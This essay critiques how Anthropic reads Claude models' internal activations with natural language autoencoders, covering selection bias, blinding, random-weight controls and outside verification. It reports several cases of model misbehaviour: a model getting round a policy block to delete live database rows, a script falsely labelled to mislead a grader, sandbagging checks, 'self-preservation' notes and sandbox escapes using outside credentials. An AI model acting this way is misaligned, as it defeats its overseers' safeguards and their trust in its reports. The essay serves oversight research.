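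A reader would notice the missing note by comparing the reasoning with the answer. The NLA's output suggests a possible motive, but the model may have left the note out by accident. If the motive is right, the note should be missing more often in runs where the NLA's output mentions a lenient grader. Anthropic could test this by repeating the task.

In another example, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows from a company's live database. The model wrote that it could use a workaround or hand the deletion back to the user, then used the workaround. The NLA's output from just before this step suggested that the model believed it already had the user's approval. If so, the model was confused rather than defiant, and its developers should address that confusion.

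The NLA mentioned an approval, but there was none in the transcript. Anthropic treats the approval as something the model hallucinated. However, when an NLA mentions a king or a book that is not in a text, researchers count it as a confabulation by the NLA. Either explanation could be true here, and the description would look the same in both cases. One could test this by adding a line to the prompt saying that the user has not approved anything. If a false belief caused the deletion, the model should then stop and ask more often.

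The self-preservation finding depends heavily on the wording of the NLA's descriptions. While the model was writing notes, the NLA produced descriptions such as "authoritative self-preservation document". Anthropic points out that this wording is impersonal and expresses no desire to survive, and does not consider the behavior concerning in itself. The notes were meant to carry information into a later session, so "self-preservation" may only have been the verbalizer's label for that.

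Two of the themes are also opposites: the activations supposedly represented a destructive action as forbidden in some transcripts and as permitted in others. Both could happen, but together they can account for almost any transcript in which a model deletes something. Anthropic does not report how many transcripts fell under each theme, so readers cannot tell which problem is more common. It also does not describe a second method that confirmed the readings. Most of the activations came from an early version of Opus 5, so the released model may differ.

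The June system card for Claude Mythos 5 makes a similar claim, that Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate the model knows its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them. The meaning of "knows" matters here, because if the prompt forbids an action, the model's activations will probably contain information about that rule, just as they do about the rest of the prompt. A useful comparison would be with transcripts where the user has allowed the same action. If the descriptions still labeled the action transgressive, they would reflect what such actions are usually like rather than how the model represented this one.

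The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that suppressing the model's representations of evaluation awareness increased its deceptive behavior by more than it had in recent earlier models. This result bears directly on whether the model uses those representations, and researchers can count deceptive replies without having to trust a description of what the representations mean. However, suppression can also damage unrelated abilities, so the result is only as reliable as the comparison with other interventions of the same size.

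Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model released in November, expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. This makes part of the problem easier, because reading a suspicion that the model has written down doesn't require a white-box tool. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use. Its assessment draws on interpretability research, but also on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and tests by outside organizations, so even if the overall assessment proves correct, that will not show whether the interpretability part was right.

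### Choosing what to read

The choice of what to examine in each of these cases can make a tool look better than it is. In the Opus 5 search, a monitoring system had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and the investigator had instructions to find mismatches between the model's internals and its words. Suppose the NLA's output mentions a grader in one of every five transcripts of office work, whether or not the model misbehaves. The investigator would then find many such mentions in the flagged transcripts, and graders would become a leading theme even if they had nothing to do with the misbehavior. Anthropic could rule this out by running the same search on unflagged transcripts.

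The same system card gives more informative results on whether Opus 5 was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic sampled 850 transcripts and had a model grade them for signs of this on a ten-point scale. Eighteen scored above 1, and in sixteen of those, Opus 5 had found a way to get more points from the grader and decided not to use it. A reader can tell from these counts that suspicious transcripts were rare and mostly harmless. The themes from the NLA come with no such counts, so a theme could rest on hundreds of transcripts or on a handful.

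Researchers also choose which tokens to read within a transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that reading every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Even for a transcript of that length, the NLA would produce 40,000 to 50,000 snippets, at four or five per description. If only one snippet in 10,000 supported a particular story by accident, a reader looking for that story would find four or five.

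They could also get different descriptions of the same activation, because the verbalizer's output is partly random, and they could read another layer or use a version of the NLA from another point in training. These choices can change the conclusion, as the choice of layer did in the audit of the model with 47 planted habits. In that audit, mentions of reward models also spiked about halfway through the NLA's training and then fell, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they do not understand why. An investigator who used the version from the middle of training would have been more confident than one who used a later version.

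Readers cannot tell from a published example whether it was the first description anyone read or the thousandth. This does not mean that the researchers searched until they found what they wanted.

### Knowing the behavior before reading the description

Anthropic says it reads NLA descriptions for their themes instead of relying on single claims. This is sensible, because the themes are right more often than the details. But somebody has to decide what the theme is, and in a case study that person usually knows what the model did, which may bias their reading.

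The NLA's description of the carrot couplet repeatedly mentions a rabbit, but it also contains the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which has nothing to do with the prompt. The researchers treated the rabbit as a finding and the jacket as noise, a choice that the repetition justifies in this case. If the model had gone on to write about a painter, though, the jacket might have looked like a plan that the NLA had detected early.

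Mentions of deception were harder to interpret. The researchers concluded that the model had only noticed a discrepancy when the NLA's output mentioned deception in the arithmetic case, but they took a mention of misleading a grader in the macro case as evidence of what the model was trying to do. Their reason in the arithmetic case was that deception came up only at the answer itself. But they did not state in advance that a mention would count as a plan only if it came before the act, which would have let readers apply the same rule to both transcripts.

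Blinding would help with this. Suppose researchers collect ten of Mythos Preview's scripts, five with a false label and five with a true one, and remove everything from the NLA's descriptions that reveals whether the script used macros. They then give the descriptions to someone who knows only that there are five of each kind. There are 252 ways to choose five scripts out of ten, so a reader who guessed would sort them perfectly less than half a percent of the time. A second reader could try the same task with only the scripts up to the label. If only the reader with the descriptions succeeded, the NLA would have added information about what the model was going to do.

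### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes, SAEs and even some causal methods can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, where there is nothing to explain. It compares this to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan tests thousands of spots, so a few will pass by chance unless the analysis corrects for the number of tests.

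In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automated scoring method rated many of the resulting features about as easy to interpret as features from trained models. This can happen because a random network still gives different activations to different words, so an SAE can pick up patterns already in the text. The explanations of these features may be accurate, but they describe the text rather than anything the model has learned to do.

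A pattern can mislead even in a trained network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons. A neuron's sentences often had an obvious theme, but the theme seemed to change when the researchers searched a different collection of texts. Someone who had used only one collection would have been confident in a wrong account of what the neuron responds to. The Opus 5 search has a similar weakness, because its transcripts came from a narrow range of situations that had all triggered an alarm.

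The tests in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* showed that an NLA's descriptions depend on the input. But they also showed that a few false claims in a description are hard to detect, which is a problem for case studies because they tend to depend on a few claims. In the case of the script about macros, everyone agrees on the topic, but a few words about misleading a grader are in dispute.

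Researchers cannot run an NLA on a copy of Claude with random weights as a control, because the verbalizer starts from the target's own weights and a model with random weights cannot write. A comparable control would be to take activations from a different model, such as an earlier version of Claude, as it reads the same script. That model did not write the script, so it had no plan to deceive anyone. If a verbalizer trained for it also described a trick to mislead a grader, the idea would be coming from the text or the verbalizer and would not show what Mythos Preview intended.

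### When only the developer can check

Outsiders cannot repeat any of the four cases. Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so nobody else can read their activations. The Russian replies came from early versions that customers never used, and many of the Opus 5 readings came from an early version too. Outsiders cannot always reproduce the behavior either. For example, the preference for even numbers does not appear in the public version of Opus 4.6.

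Anthropic trained the model, built the tool, chose the transcripts and interpreted the results. Claude also does much of the checking. In the Opus 5 search, the investigator, the verbalizer and the model that sorted the findings were all Claude models, like the target. If Claude models share a tendency to see graders where there are none, they will agree with one another even when they are wrong, so their agreement will not be evidence that the findings are correct. The people who reviewed the themes could have caught some of these errors, but they were reading summaries that Claude had written.

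The researchers report bad results about their tools as well as good ones. Samuel Marks worked on NLAs and also on the study that found they did not help to predict the effects of prompt edits. Dan Mossing, who also worked on NLAs, later published tests in which they did badly. The case studies are mixed about the models too. The interpretation of the arithmetic case is reassuring about Claude, while the interpretation of the macro case is alarming. But readers have to rely on the researchers' judgment in both.

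Researchers who use case studies reasonably reply that some behavior exists only in frontier models. A small open model may never write a false label to get past a grader, and if it did, it might do so for different reasons. The people training a frontier model also have to find faults in its training, and they cannot wait for a perfect method. The investigation of the Russian replies found faulty data, which was worth knowing about no matter how well the NLA had described the model's beliefs.

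This is a convincing reason to do case studies, but it does not excuse leaving out the controls. Anthropic could run an NLA on unflagged transcripts, write down a prediction before reading the descriptions, or hide the model's behavior from the person who interprets the descriptions. It could also report how many transcripts, tokens and layers its researchers examined before finding each example. It already reports similar figures for behavior. In tests that Help Net Security describes, Anthropic ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep them contained. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. If system cards gave figures like these for internal findings, readers could at least see whether a theme was becoming more or less common.

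Anthropic has released its training code and NLAs for several open models, along with a website where anyone can try them. Other researchers have used these releases to test NLAs on math problems and on the causes of odd behavior, and have found weaknesses that the original case studies had not shown. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, so the basic technique does not depend on one company. But an NLA for Gemma can show only how well the method works on Gemma, so it cannot confirm what Mythos Preview was trying to do.

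For that, outsiders need access to the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, all tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. Such access can be quite limited. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's report sounds as though it could not run many tests and had to rely on something close to anecdotes. METR also worked with an early version that was better at AI research than the model Anthropic released.

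An outside team would need more than prompt access to check an internal finding. It would also need activations from the same version of the model, a working NLA for that version, and a random sample of transcripts in addition to the ones Anthropic found interesting. The team could then test the claim about Mythos Preview's script on scripts that Anthropic had never examined.
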